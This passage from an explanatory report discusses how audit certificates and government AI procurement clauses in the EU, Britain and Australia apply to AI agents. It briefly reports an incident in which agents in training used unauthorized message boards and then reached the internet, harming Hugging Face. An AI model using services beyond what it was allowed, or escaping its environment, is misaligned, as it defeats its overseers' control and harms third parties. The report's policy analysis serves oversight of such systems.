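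OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the scope of both ISO certificates. The separation between customer products and research systems is probably not complete, because some controls, such as how OpenAI manages employee logins, may apply to both.

The SOC 2 period ended eight days before the agents reached the internet, but a later end date would have made little difference as long as the audit excluded research systems. Agents in training had been using unauthorized message boards since May, well within the audited period. An accountant could have tested every relevant control on ChatGPT Enterprise that month without examining the training environment.

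The incident is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI's auditors did poor work. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected, which is consistent with sound controls on the products the auditors examined. But a buyer who took the SOC 2 report to cover all of OpenAI's agents would have been mistaken.

Customers could ask a developer to include its internal agents in a future audit, and the largest might succeed. But they have less incentive to ask than it may seem, because the harm fell on Hugging Face, whose protection could not depend on what OpenAI's customers had asked for. The GSA's clause normally exempts tools that a contractor uses only internally, so it would not usually cover these agents either.

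### Purchasing terms in the EU, Britain and Australia

Other governments could push vendors for the same limits, which would give vendors less reason to make a separate edition for each government. So far, those governments' standard terms for AI have focused on other risks.

The EU has voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which the European Commission's network of public buyers updated in March 2025. The fuller version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. A city could use the oversight and security clauses to demand narrow permissions for an agent, but it would have to write the details itself, because the clauses do not specify which tools an agent may use.

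Britain's 2025 procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017, is mainly about transparency. It gives public buyers questions to ask suppliers about whether they used AI to write their bids or will use it to deliver the service. If a supplier answers that it plans to use an agent, the buyer could negotiate limits on the agent.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for buying AI systems and for buying services in which the supplier uses AI. The 2025 versions also left it to the buyer to set an agent's individual permissions. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is far more specific, and an Australian agency could write its recommendations into a contract as duties. The British, Canadian and New Zealand governments also helped write the guidance, and if their agencies did the same, a vendor would face the same requirements from several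 governments.
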